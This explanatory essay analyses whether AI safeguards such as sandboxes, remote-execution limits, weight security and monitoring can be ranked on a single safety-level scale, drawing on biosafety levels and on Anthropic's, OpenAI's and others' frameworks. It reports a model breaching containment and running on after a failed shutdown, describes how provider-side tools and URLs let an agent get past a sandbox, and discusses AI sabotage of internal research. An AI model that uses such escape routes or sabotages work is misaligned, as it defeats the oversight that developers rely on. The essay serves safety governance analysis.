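# Can AI containment and control requirements be ranked on one safety level scale?

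## What a level scale assumes, and the boundaries AI safeguards protect

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will test a model and what protections they will apply. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The frameworks commonly require stricter protections if tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as help to make a biological weapon. Some developers arrange these requirements in numbered levels, as in Anthropic's well-known AI Safety Levels, and each level should include everything in the levels below it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists another example, whose Level 3 groups red-teaming (testers playing the attacker), phased release, encryption and multi-party control of access under a single number.

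A numbered list of this kind is a level scale. It is easy to remember and to write into a rule. It also assumes that a higher level includes at least as much of every protection as a lower one.

One developer might keep its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model and let whoever copies them run it) on a closed network that very few employees can enter, but give its agents (programs in which the model acts by itself) free access to the internet. Another might cut its agents off from the internet completely, but leave its weights on a server behind an ordinary password. The first developer is safer against theft, while the second is safer against an agent that starts attacking other people's websites. Someone who worries about both dangers cannot say which developer is safer overall without deciding how much each danger matters, but a level scale has to give each developer a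 single number.

### Four safeguards and what each leaves open

A boundary is a line that something must not cross unchecked, and a safeguard is a technical or organisational measure that protects the boundary. Four kinds of safeguard are common in AI work.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which an agent's commands run. It protects outside systems and data from the agent. The model itself runs outside the sandbox. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that its testing software also stays outside and sends the model's commands in. AISI's main worry at present is that an agent will damage infrastructure by accident, though it increasingly runs tests in which the agent is supposed to try to escape. AISI classifies isolation by which tools the agent gets, how well the host machine is shielded, and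 what the network lets through, so even this one boundary has several parts.

A sandbox does not control what an agent does within its permitted reach. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in *Isolation Levels* that isolation "bounds where the agent can go, not what it does", and advises testers to have a person review the agent's actions live in high-risk runs. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a filter that lets an agent fetch pages from listed sites and blocks most uploads, but even with a short list, the web address in a request can carry some data out. A sandbox also does not protect the model's weights from theft, because the weights are stored outside it.

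Limits on remote execution restrict the work an agent can trigger on machines outside the sandbox. Many model providers offer services that run such work. AISI's *Standard Tools* lists tools for its testing software, including some that run shell commands and need a sandbox. Another, called Code Execution, runs Python on the model provider's own machines, and web search can also run there. The sandbox's network rules don't apply to work on those machines. METR tells testers to treat switching on a provider's tool as granting network access, because the provider's servers can reach the whole internet regardless of which sites the tester permits. An agent can therefore read the live web even if its sandbox is perfectly sealed. Refusing such requests closes that route but doesn't stop an agent from breaking out of the sandbox directly.

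Weight security protects the stored model from theft by insiders and by outsiders ranging from lone criminals to the intelligence services of large states. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) concentrates on the weights because training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing power and data, but running a stolen one takes far less. A thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent for about 750 words, and the model's basic design, which may be possible to infer from the weights. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

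RAND's study covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It excludes tampering and misuse of a model by customers with legitimate access. Securing weights also does little to protect a company's know-how, which a later RAND report on algorithmic insights describes as scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Once a developer has published the weights, guarding any particular copy has no value.

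Monitoring means recording and reviewing what models and people do so that someone can detect harm and stop it. It fits awkwardly beside the other three because an action can go unnoticed at any of their boundaries. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which detects trouble and allows a response, from security, which limits what an AI system can reach. In the arrangement OpenAI described in August 2026, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word fragment) and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't.

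Monitoring and shutdown happen after the agent has begun to act. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says the purpose is to let responders step in before incidents escalate, which implies that incidents will occur. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a system for halting models in its research clusters, cuts off output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but that figure leaves out the time taken to make the decision. In September 2026, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring flagged that a model had breached its containment within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Monitoring also misses any activity that nobody has connected to it. Before OpenAI revised its system that summer, it did not monitor every run in which a model used tools.

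### When one arrangement includes another

A profile lists the strength of protection at each boundary separately. Suppose an inspector rates two boundaries, sandbox and weights, from 0 (no protection) to 3 (the strongest available). The first developer above has the profile (0,3) and the second has (3,0).

One profile includes another if it rates at least as high at every boundary. If neither includes the other, the two are incomparable. Profiles therefore form a partial order, in which some pairs may have no ranking between them. People's heights form a total order because any two can be compared, allowing for ties. A level scale is a chain, which is a selection from a partial order in which any two items can be compared, such as (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), (3,3).

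The join of two profiles is the least demanding profile that satisfies both, and it has the higher of the two ratings at each boundary. Taking the lower rating at each boundary instead gives the most demanding profile that both include.

| Profile A | Profile B | Does either include the other? | Join | Greatest common lower profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | (3,2) | B includes A | (3,2) | (1,1) |
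| (2,1) | (1,3) | Neither | (2,3) | (1,1) |
| (0,3) | (3,0) | Neither | (3,3) | (0,0) |

A lattice is a partial order in which every two items have both a join and a greatest common lower item. Profiles form a lattice, so a regulator can still combine two incomparable demands into one definite demand. Dorothy Denning used the same structure in the 1970s to model the flow of classified information. Requirement sets also form a lattice. A requirement set lists the protections that a given model and use must have, without an overall rank. One set includes another if it contains every item in the other, and the join of two sets is their union.

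### Counting what a single scale leaves out

A profile is a list of four ratings from 0 to 3, one for each boundary, in the order sandbox, remote execution, weights, monitoring. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible profiles and 256 × 255 ÷ 2 = 32,640 pairs of profiles.

On one boundary, there are 16 ordered pairs of ratings, and in 10 of them the first rating is no higher than the second. Over four boundaries, that gives 10⁴ = 10,000 ordered pairs of profiles in which the first is at or below the second. Removing the 256 that pair a profile with itself leaves 9,744 comparable pairs. The other 22,896 pairs, about 70%, are incomparable.

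A chain can hold at most 13 of the 256 profiles, because each step up adds at least one point to the total, which ranges from 0 to 12.

Most level scales are much coarser than that. A four-level scale might raise every boundary together, from (0,0,0,0) to (3,3,3,3). On that scale, a project that needs only the strongest sandbox, (3,0,0,0), has to round up to (3,3,3,3), which adds nine steps of protection it doesn't need. If all 256 profiles were equally likely as needs, the average surplus would be about 4.5 steps, because the highest of the four ratings averages 2.62, applying it to all four boundaries takes 10.47 steps, and the average need is only 6. A finer scale helps some projects more than others. With 13 levels that raise the boundaries one at a time in rotation, sandbox first, (3,0,0,0) rounds up to (3,2,2,2) and the surplus drops to six. A project that needs only the strongest monitoring,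 (0,0,0,3), still has a surplus of nine.

A step is a crude unit because steps can take very different amounts of work. Switching off a provider's web search takes one line in a settings file. To protect against the most capable states, the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) calls for purpose-built facilities and hardware that a company must plan years ahead. A surplus of three steps in weight security could therefore cost more than all the other surpluses together.

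Real needs are correlated, so the assumption that every need is equally likely is also wrong, and it makes the case against scales look stronger than it is. A model that can break into computer networks, for example, is both worth stealing and dangerous if its own agents escape. OpenAI's judgement in August 2026 that its Astra model might have critical cyber capability led it both to require its strictest security for Astra workloads and to extend monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Microsoft's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), likewise requires stronger security for models with higher risk levels. Safeguards also overlap. To protect weights from spies, Thiergart and colleagues specify a network with no external connections, which would also contain an agent, although their first draft includes nothing specific to misaligned AI.

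The average surplus is smaller if needs at different boundaries are correlated. If half of all projects needed the same rating at every boundary and the rest were spread evenly across the 256 profiles, the average would halve, to about 2.2 steps. But some projects do have uneven needs. A team that downloads a model with public weights and tests the model's hacking ability on the team's own machines needs a very strong sandbox, but it has no secret weights to guard and no model provider whose tools it must restrict. It probably also wants someone to watch the run. Its profile is roughly (3,0,0,2), to which the four-level scale adds seven steps. One model can also have different needs at different times. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI says that models still in development may not yet have completed their safety training, so research settings differ from those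 in which customers use released models.

### Four claims about a scale

People who defend or attack level scales often have different claims in mind. The weakest claim is that a scale is consistent, meaning that each level includes the ones below it. The four-level scale is consistent by construction. A scale with only two levels, "nothing" and "everything", would be too, which suggests that consistency is only a weak point in a scale's favor.

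No scale over these boundaries can fit every case exactly. The four-level scale fits 4 of the 256 profiles, and no other scale could fit more than 13.

Rounding up to a higher safety level is safe only if the scale covers every boundary that matters and the extra protection does no harm elsewhere. Defenders of a single scale usually argue that rounding up is safe, and they have a good point that too much protection seems a better mistake than too little. But even the highest level on a scale designed for the theft of weights offers no assurance about customers who misuse a model through its ordinary interface. Extra protection can also do harm by using computing power and delaying work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Its stricter containment rules also left a significant number of workloads paused until engineers could move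 them to new environments. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work; otherwise, the rules would have delayed research meant to make models safer.

The strongest assumption behind a level scale is that two systems at the same level are equally protected. Although a scale rounds a project's needs up, it rounds a system's achievements down. A system earns only the highest level whose demands it meets at every boundary, so its weakest boundary determines its level. On the four-level scale, the profile (3,3,3,0) is therefore at Level 0, along with (0,0,0,0) and 173 other profiles. Both developers from the opening example are also at Level 0, which is correct but doesn't help anyone choose between them.

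The 256 profiles can always be ranked. The simplest way is to add up the ratings, which never places a profile above one that includes it. Since a ranking always exists, a scale should be judged by the information it loses. Adding up puts (1,1,1,1), with 4 points, above (3,0,0,0), with 3, which is the wrong order if the danger is an agent breaking out of its sandbox. It also gives the same total of 6 to 44 profiles, no two of which are comparable. These include (3,3,0,0), which contains its agents but leaves the weights unsecured and unmonitored, and (0,0,3,3), which secures the weights and monitors its agents but does not contain them.

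## Biosafety levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

The best-known level scale in AI is Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) modelled them loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. The World Health Organization (WHO) had dropped fixed levels from its laboratory manual three years earlier. Anthropic has since moved away from fixed levels too, though for different reasons.

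### Four kinds of laboratory

The US levels come from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, a joint handbook from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health. Level 1 is for organisms that don't normally make healthy adults ill, such as harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli*, and staff can work at an open bench. At Level 2, for moderate hazards such as *Salmonella*, the laboratory restricts entry, and staff use a ventilated cabinet for work that might throw droplets into the air. Level 3, for organisms that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, adds two sets of self-closing doors and ventilation that draws air inward. At Level 4, for agents such as Ebola virus, staff wear full-body suits with their own air supply or work through gloves fixed into sealed cabinets, and they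 shower before leaving.

Each biosafety level keeps the precautions of the one below and adds more. This works well because nearly all the precautions serve one purpose, to stop the organism from infecting staff or getting out. Biosafety covers accidental exposure and release, and WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) covers theft and misuse in a separate chapter on biosecurity. Anthropic borrowed a scale designed for accidents and used it for theft, misuse and escape as well.

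### Air flows only one way through a door

A containment laboratory has lower air pressure than the corridor outside, so when someone opens the door, air flows in and airborne organisms stay inside. A clean room, where companies make computer chips or fill vials with sterile medicine, has higher pressure than the corridor, so air flows out and carries dust and microbes away from the product. Both rooms have expensive filters, airlocks and strict clothing rules, but they can't be ranked from less to more protected, because raising the pressure to protect the product makes a room worse at containing what is inside.

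Some work needs both kinds of protection. A factory that fills vials with a live-virus vaccine has to keep microbes out of the vials and the virus out of the corridor. Engineers can meet both demands by replacing a single door with a two-door airlock kept at a lower pressure than the rooms on either side, so that air flows into it from both. In the terms of the previous section, the two demands have a join, but only because of this change to the design.

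The same trade-off appears on a smaller scale in the cabinets where staff handle organisms. A Class I cabinet draws air in through its open front, which protects the worker and the surroundings. A Class II cabinet adds a downward stream of filtered air that also protects the material on the work surface, such as a cell culture. WHO warns that the complicated airflow in a Class II cabinet is easy to disturb, for example by putting the cabinet in the wrong part of the room, so a Class I cabinet may protect the worker more reliably. WHO suggests that Class I may be the better choice where the material needs no protection.

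Laboratory airflow proves that two kinds of protection can be impossible to rank, but most AI safeguards conflict less often than this example suggests. A strong sandbox doesn't make model weights easier to steal, and a developer with enough money could strengthen all four of the boundaries in the previous section at once.

### What WHO put in place of levels

Earlier editions of WHO's manual sorted organisms into risk groups and laboratories into biosafety levels. WHO found that readers had come to think an organism's risk group determined the biosafety level it needed. The danger also depends on what people do with the organism and how well they do it. A sealed vial of blood containing Ebola virus harms nobody until someone comes into contact with the blood. WHO points out that people ran rapid tests for COVID-19 outside any laboratory, while those who isolated the live virus worked under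 much tighter containment.

Under the 2020 manual, a laboratory rates the likelihood of an accident and the severity of its consequences, then chooses precautions by comparing the result with the risk it is prepared to accept. Core requirements apply to every laboratory, and WHO expects them to be enough for most clinical and diagnostic work. Where the risk is higher, the laboratory adds heightened control measures selected to fit the hazard. For example, a procedure that creates a fine mist needs equipment to capture it. Other options include sealed windows, on-site waste treatment, respirators and staff immunisation. Maximum containment measures are for work in which an accident could be catastrophic, such as experiments with a virus that no longer exists in the wild. Very few laboratories in the world can implement these measures, and WHO considers it impossible to write one list of them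 for every case.

This is close to a system of requirement sets. Every laboratory's set includes the core requirements. Beyond those, one laboratory may seal its windows and treat its waste on site while another immunises its staff and gives them respirators, and neither set includes the other. WHO still ranks its three broad groups. It mainly gave up the idea that all laboratories in the middle group should take the same measures.

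WHO also suggests that rounding up may not always be safe, because staff who wear several layers of gloves lose dexterity and may be more likely to have an accident. But WHO made the manual flexible mainly so that countries with little money could afford and maintain the precautions.

The drawback of this flexibility is that each laboratory decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, within the limits of national law. Inspectors also need more time and expertise to judge whether a laboratory assessed its own risks well than to check off a list of features for Level 3.

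Unlike WHO, US authorities kept the four levels and a parallel series for work with animals in the sixth edition of their handbook, which also came out in 2020. The handbook advised laboratories to choose a level by assessing the risk. But some work did not fit a single level. During the pandemic, the CDC advised that staff who concentrated virus from wastewater samples could work in a Level 2 laboratory with one-way airflow and Level 3 precautions.

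### Anthropic's levels from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that an AI Safety Level (ASL) was primarily a set of safety measures, like a biosafety level. For convenience, it also applied the label to models, so an "ASL-3 model" was one capable enough to need ASL-3 measures. The label therefore referred to both the hazard and the protection, the same confusion that had concerned WHO.

The 2023 policy set two lists of requirements for each level. Containment measures were conditions for training and storing a model, and deployment measures were conditions for letting anyone use it. To reach ASL-3, the company had to satisfy both lists and everything at ASL-2. For containment, its security had to make criminals and other non-state attackers unlikely to steal the weights, and prevent even a state from stealing them without significant expense. For deployment, experts had to try to extract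 seriously dangerous help from the model and fail. Containment covered both theft by an outsider and a model escaping by itself during internal use.

A model was ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined those signs as succeeding at half of a set of test tasks. A model that could copy itself but knew no biology would still have had to go through the tests for weapons misuse, which is an example of the rounding up described in the previous section. Anthropic also doubted that such a model could overcome even simple security measures.

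Anthropic could not copy the biosafety levels completely, because Level 4 laboratories handle viruses that already exist, while the higher AI levels were for models that nobody had built. It therefore defined only the levels up to ASL-3 in detail and promised to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. It also promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its existing protections.

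A changelog at the end of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the later changes. In October 2024, the company stopped assigning the levels to models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) defines ASL Standards as sets of technical and operational measures, and separate capability thresholds determine when a model needs them. The self-copying test became a checkpoint that prompted further testing, because Anthropic no longer thought the abilities being tested required ASL-3.

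From then on, security and deployment also had separate standards. Anthropic explained that reaching a threshold would require an upgrade to "the ASL-3 Security Standard or the ASL-3 Deployment Standard". A model could therefore have two different required levels, such as Level 3 for security and Level 2 for deployment safeguards.

Anthropic's plans for the deployment and security standards had little in common. For deployment, it planned to vet users who needed looser restrictions, run classifiers (AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content) in real time, review conversations afterwards, and respond quickly to jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's restrictions. For security, it planned to require more than one person's approval for access to the model weights, allow only approved software on staff computers, sweep its offices for listening devices,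 and plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

Even the deployment standard depended on who was using the model. Safeguards for general access had to withstand intensive attacks by testers, but Anthropic accepted a combination of access controls and monitoring for internal use and sufficiently trusted outsiders.

In March 2025, Anthropic abandoned its promise to define each level's tests before it built models at the level below, saying that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It would instead reconsider the whole list of thresholds every time it upgraded its safeguards. By then, it had added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and had split its threshold for AI research into two. Anthropic's reason concerns capabilities rather than protections, but it still weakens the case for a level scale, because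 if models acquire dangerous abilities in no fixed order, there is less reason to expect that they will need protections in a fixed order.

### The May 2025 change to ASL-3 security

In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Until then, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic justified the change separately for each of the two thresholds that called for ASL-3 security.

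One threshold, CBRN-3, concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic was concerned that many people would gain access to a model without its restrictions. It thought a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any forbidden question, was more likely to lead to this than theft. Only a few employees might be able to steal the model, and Anthropic judged that they did not significantly affect the overall risk.

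This argument is reasonable, but it leaves out how long each kind of failure lasts. A company can block a jailbreak once it knows about it, but nobody can recall stolen weights after the thief has published them. Suppose there is a 20% chance in a given year that someone publishes a universal jailbreak, which then works for two weeks, and a 1% chance that an insider steals the weights and publishes them. The jailbreak contributes 0.4 expected weeks of unrestricted public access, and the theft contributes 0.52, even counting only the first year after it happens. These numbers are invented, and a thief might well keep the weights private, but the example shows that a jailbreak can be 20 times as likely as a theft without being the bigger problem.

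The other threshold, AI R&D-4, concerned models that could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The danger was that the AI would sabotage work inside the company, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Stricter rules about which employees can copy the weights would do almost nothing to prevent this, because the weights would not have to leave the company and the model already has access to the systems it would damage.

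Anthropic did have a separate requirement for this danger. If a model crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the company had to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It also said that it was increasingly hard to be confident about this, so it published a report on sabotage risk anyway. AI R&D-4 therefore had a requirement set, made up of a security standard and a written argument about the model's behaviour, although Anthropic did not describe it that way.

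The May 2025 change is the clearest case in which Anthropic reasoned about boundaries one at a time. It asked who would have to cross which boundary for the harm to happen, and it relaxed a safeguard that did not protect that boundary. But it kept the name "ASL-3 security" for a standard that was weaker on May 15 than on May 13, so anyone who knew only the number could not have noticed the change. Anthropic also activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that month, so a sceptic could suspect that it weakened the standard to make it easier to meet. The timing doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a good reason to want the list of attackers the safeguards are meant to stop, as well as the level.

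### Version 3 and the move to safety arguments

In February 2026, Anthropic completely rewrote the policy and gave three main reasons (Anthropic, 2026). The thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory study gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish.

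Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to meet the higher levels alone. RAND, for instance, considers the top level of its scale for model weight security unattainable at present. Anthropic could have solved that problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

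As of December 2, Anthropic listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, as current. In it, the company calls specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". It now prefers to say what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument has to cover. For a model that could help amateurs make known biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. The argument will probably need evidence that jailbreaks are hard to find and sustain, and some precautions against opportunistic thieves, but the developer can choose the methods.

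The old levels remain as names for protections that already exist. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections, for example, but it no longer has a plan for an ASL-4.

The policy has replaced the scale with a table of thresholds. The version below lists the industry-wide recommendations by the danger each one addresses.

| Capability of the AI | Misuse by customers | Theft of weights | Misuse by insiders | Sabotage by the AI |
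|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps amateurs make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams | Opportunistic thieves | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Replaces rare experts in designing new ones | Well-resourced groups | Well-resourced groups, roughly RAND's SL4 | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Could sabotage important work that relies on it | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Restricted access, code review, monitoring, tests of ability and intent |
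| Automates or greatly speeds up research | Any user, including those with the backing of leading states | The same attackers, roughly SL4 | All staff, up to the chief executive | The same measures, to a greater degree |

Protection against new weapons includes protection against known ones, and the requirements for automated research include everything else in the table. But protection against sabotage neither includes protection against either kind of weapon nor is included in it. Of the six pairs of rows, four have a clear order and two are incomparable, so a single scale would have to leave out a row or give one a higher level than its requirements call for.

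The last row also concerns insiders. Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not need to stop a sophisticated employee, but it thinks a developer whose AI can automate research should be able to stop its own chief executive from misusing that AI.

The table has no separate entry for sandboxes or remote execution. These are matters of practice, which Anthropic now covers in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has separate headings for weight security, sandboxing during training and testing, sandboxing in internal use, the review of code changes, and several kinds of monitoring.

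One of the smaller changes in version 3.4 resembles the laboratory door problem. Anthropic had promised to show the full text of these reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, so that employees could object if the public version was misleading. It now promises to show it to at least 200 employees, because some of the information is too sensitive to share more widely. The two protections conflict here, because letting more people check the company's reasoning makes secrets harder to keep.

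Anthropic says it gave up its scale because control lists are too rigid and one company can't solve a collective problem. The history doesn't show that it had concluded that boundaries are incomparable. Its trouble with ambiguous tests would also affect requirement sets, since someone still has to decide when a model needs them. The order among the rows is an inference from the table that Anthropic does not draw. But the company kept running into differences between dangers whenever it had to apply the scale to a particular one.

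### The case for the earlier commitments

The strongest complaint about version 3 is that its commitments are much harder to break than those in earlier versions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original policy as a promise to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. An outsider could, at least in principle, show that Anthropic had broken these commitments by identifying a model that it had trained or deployed without the safeguards required at that model's level.

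Precise rules also made small failures visible. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The delay put nobody in danger, and the company sensibly extended the interval to six months so that its staff didn't have to rush. A similarly small failure would be hard to identify under a rule that required a "strong argument".

Anthropic agrees that the old policy achieved a good deal. It developed better classifiers because it had to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, and the standard proved practical to meet. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. These successes all come from the part of the scale that Anthropic had defined in detail and could meet alone, so they don't show that ASL-4 would have worked as well.

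The new approach has had one serious test so far, involving the threshold for automated research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if, among other conditions, AI is plausibly responsible for a large part of a doubling in the rate of progress, which it defines as two years' worth of normal progress in one. If models normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, they would improve by a factor of 81 at the doubled rate, because the gains multiply.

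In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still thought it more likely that the models had not crossed the threshold by that date.

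A figure of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 supports Anthropic's complaint that thresholds are ambiguous. No scale or set of requirements would have made that measurement easier. On November 10, the company told investors that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner objects that readers can't assess this decision because Anthropic has not published enough of the forecasts behind it. Safety arguments in general have the same weakness. Anthropic admits that one developer's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's, and thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

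Meeting the threshold triggered Anthropic's plans for ambitious security research, closer logging of its own AI development, better testing and externally reviewed reports, but it did not automatically stop anything. Anthropic has also committed to delay if it has clear evidence of being well ahead of its competitors but can't yet make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors can make such a case and it has not yet matched them.

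Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This counts against the fear that a company will never slow down without a binding rule. But the decision is voluntary, and pausing general release does not by itself prevent sabotage by models that the company uses internally.

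Some of the new commitments are easy to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a goal of finding jailbreaks of its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. The deadline was January 1, 2027. Anthropic compared its automated system with the programme's results from April to September 2026 and declared the goal complete on October 6. Anthropic judged its own result, but it had set the deadline and the standard of comparison in advance, without using safety levels.

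Version 3 dropped the level scale and the unconditional promise to pause at the same time, but Anthropic could have kept either one without the other. A policy could require code review, restricted access and monitoring for a model capable of sabotage, and strong classifiers and secure weights for a model capable of helping with weapons. It could also commit the company to stop training if any of these is missing. An outsider could check each safeguard, and would learn more from hearing which one was missing than from hearing that the company had fallen short of ASL-3.

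## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU code divide risks and safeguards

Anthropic started with one safety level for a whole model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) instead rate a model separately for each kind of danger. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's code of practice also calls for separate ratings. Developers can voluntarily follow the chapter to meet some of their binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

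Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026) that OpenAI had begun to replace its framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the 2025 thresholds to classify its Astra model.

| Framework | What it ranks | What it keeps separate | How a capability finding triggers safeguards |
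|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | Capability in each of three risk categories, as High or Critical | The risk categories; security, misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the model | Each threshold has a short list of safeguards, and an internal group judges whether they are good enough |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Capability in each risk domain; strength of weight security | Weight security and deployment safeguards | Each critical level has a recommended security level and needs a safety argument that a company body approves |
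| EU code, *Safety and Security Chapter* | Capability tiers, which each developer defines for each risk | Safety measures and security measures | The developer checks the model against its own tiers; the list of security measures is the same whichever risk is high |

### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in a category if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It is Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. In biology, for example, a High model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, while a Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI dropped the framework's Low and Medium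 ratings because they played no part in its decisions.

A model rated High in self-improvement needs only security that meets OpenAI's High standard. A model rated High in biology needs the same security, plus safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model rated High in cybersecurity needs both of these, plus safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing goals its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal use. If a model is rated Critical in any category, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

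OpenAI rates a model as below High, High or Critical in each of three categories, which gives 27 possible combinations. These lead to only five responses, each stricter than the one before: no extra safeguards, security safeguards, security and misuse safeguards, all three kinds of safeguards, or a halt. OpenAI therefore has something close to a five-level scale, even though it rates each danger separately.

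The chain depends on treating "safeguards against misuse" as one item. A filter that blocks questions about growing pathogens does not stop a customer from breaking into a bank's network. If biological and cyber misuse count as separate items, and one model is High only in biology while another is High only in cybersecurity, neither model's set of requirements contains the other's. OpenAI's procedure fits separate items better, because staff must work out how each harm could happen and choose safeguards for each route.

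The framework leaves the strength of those safeguards to judgement. OpenAI gives examples but warns that they are not a definitive checklist. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, assesses whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and senior leadership can reject the group's advice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the document is a weak commitment because it contains little about assurance, the evidence that a safeguard works.

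OpenAI may also relax its requirements in a category if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Two High models could therefore have different safeguards at different times, depending on what a competitor has released.

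Ratings are even harder to compare between companies. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the normal rate of progress. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. A model could cross Anthropic's threshold and still be well short of OpenAI's.

### What happened when a model reached Critical

The 2025 framework did not list safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI said it had no such models and expected to update the document before it built one. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The announcement also covered the safeguards OpenAI required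 at this level, including monitoring, alignment work and protection against cyber abuse.

OpenAI was therefore still deciding the requirements for its highest rating when it had a model that might need them. A requirement set would not have prevented this, since someone has to write it in time. But a rule to halt was at least usable before anyone knew what the full set should contain.

The 2025 framework also tied its misalignment safeguards for High cyber models to large-scale internal deployment, a category that may not cover a test run. Later documents cover earlier stages of development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) continues. This requirement depends on the kind of work, regardless of the model's rating.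 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also divides safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release.

### Google DeepMind's security levels and safety cases

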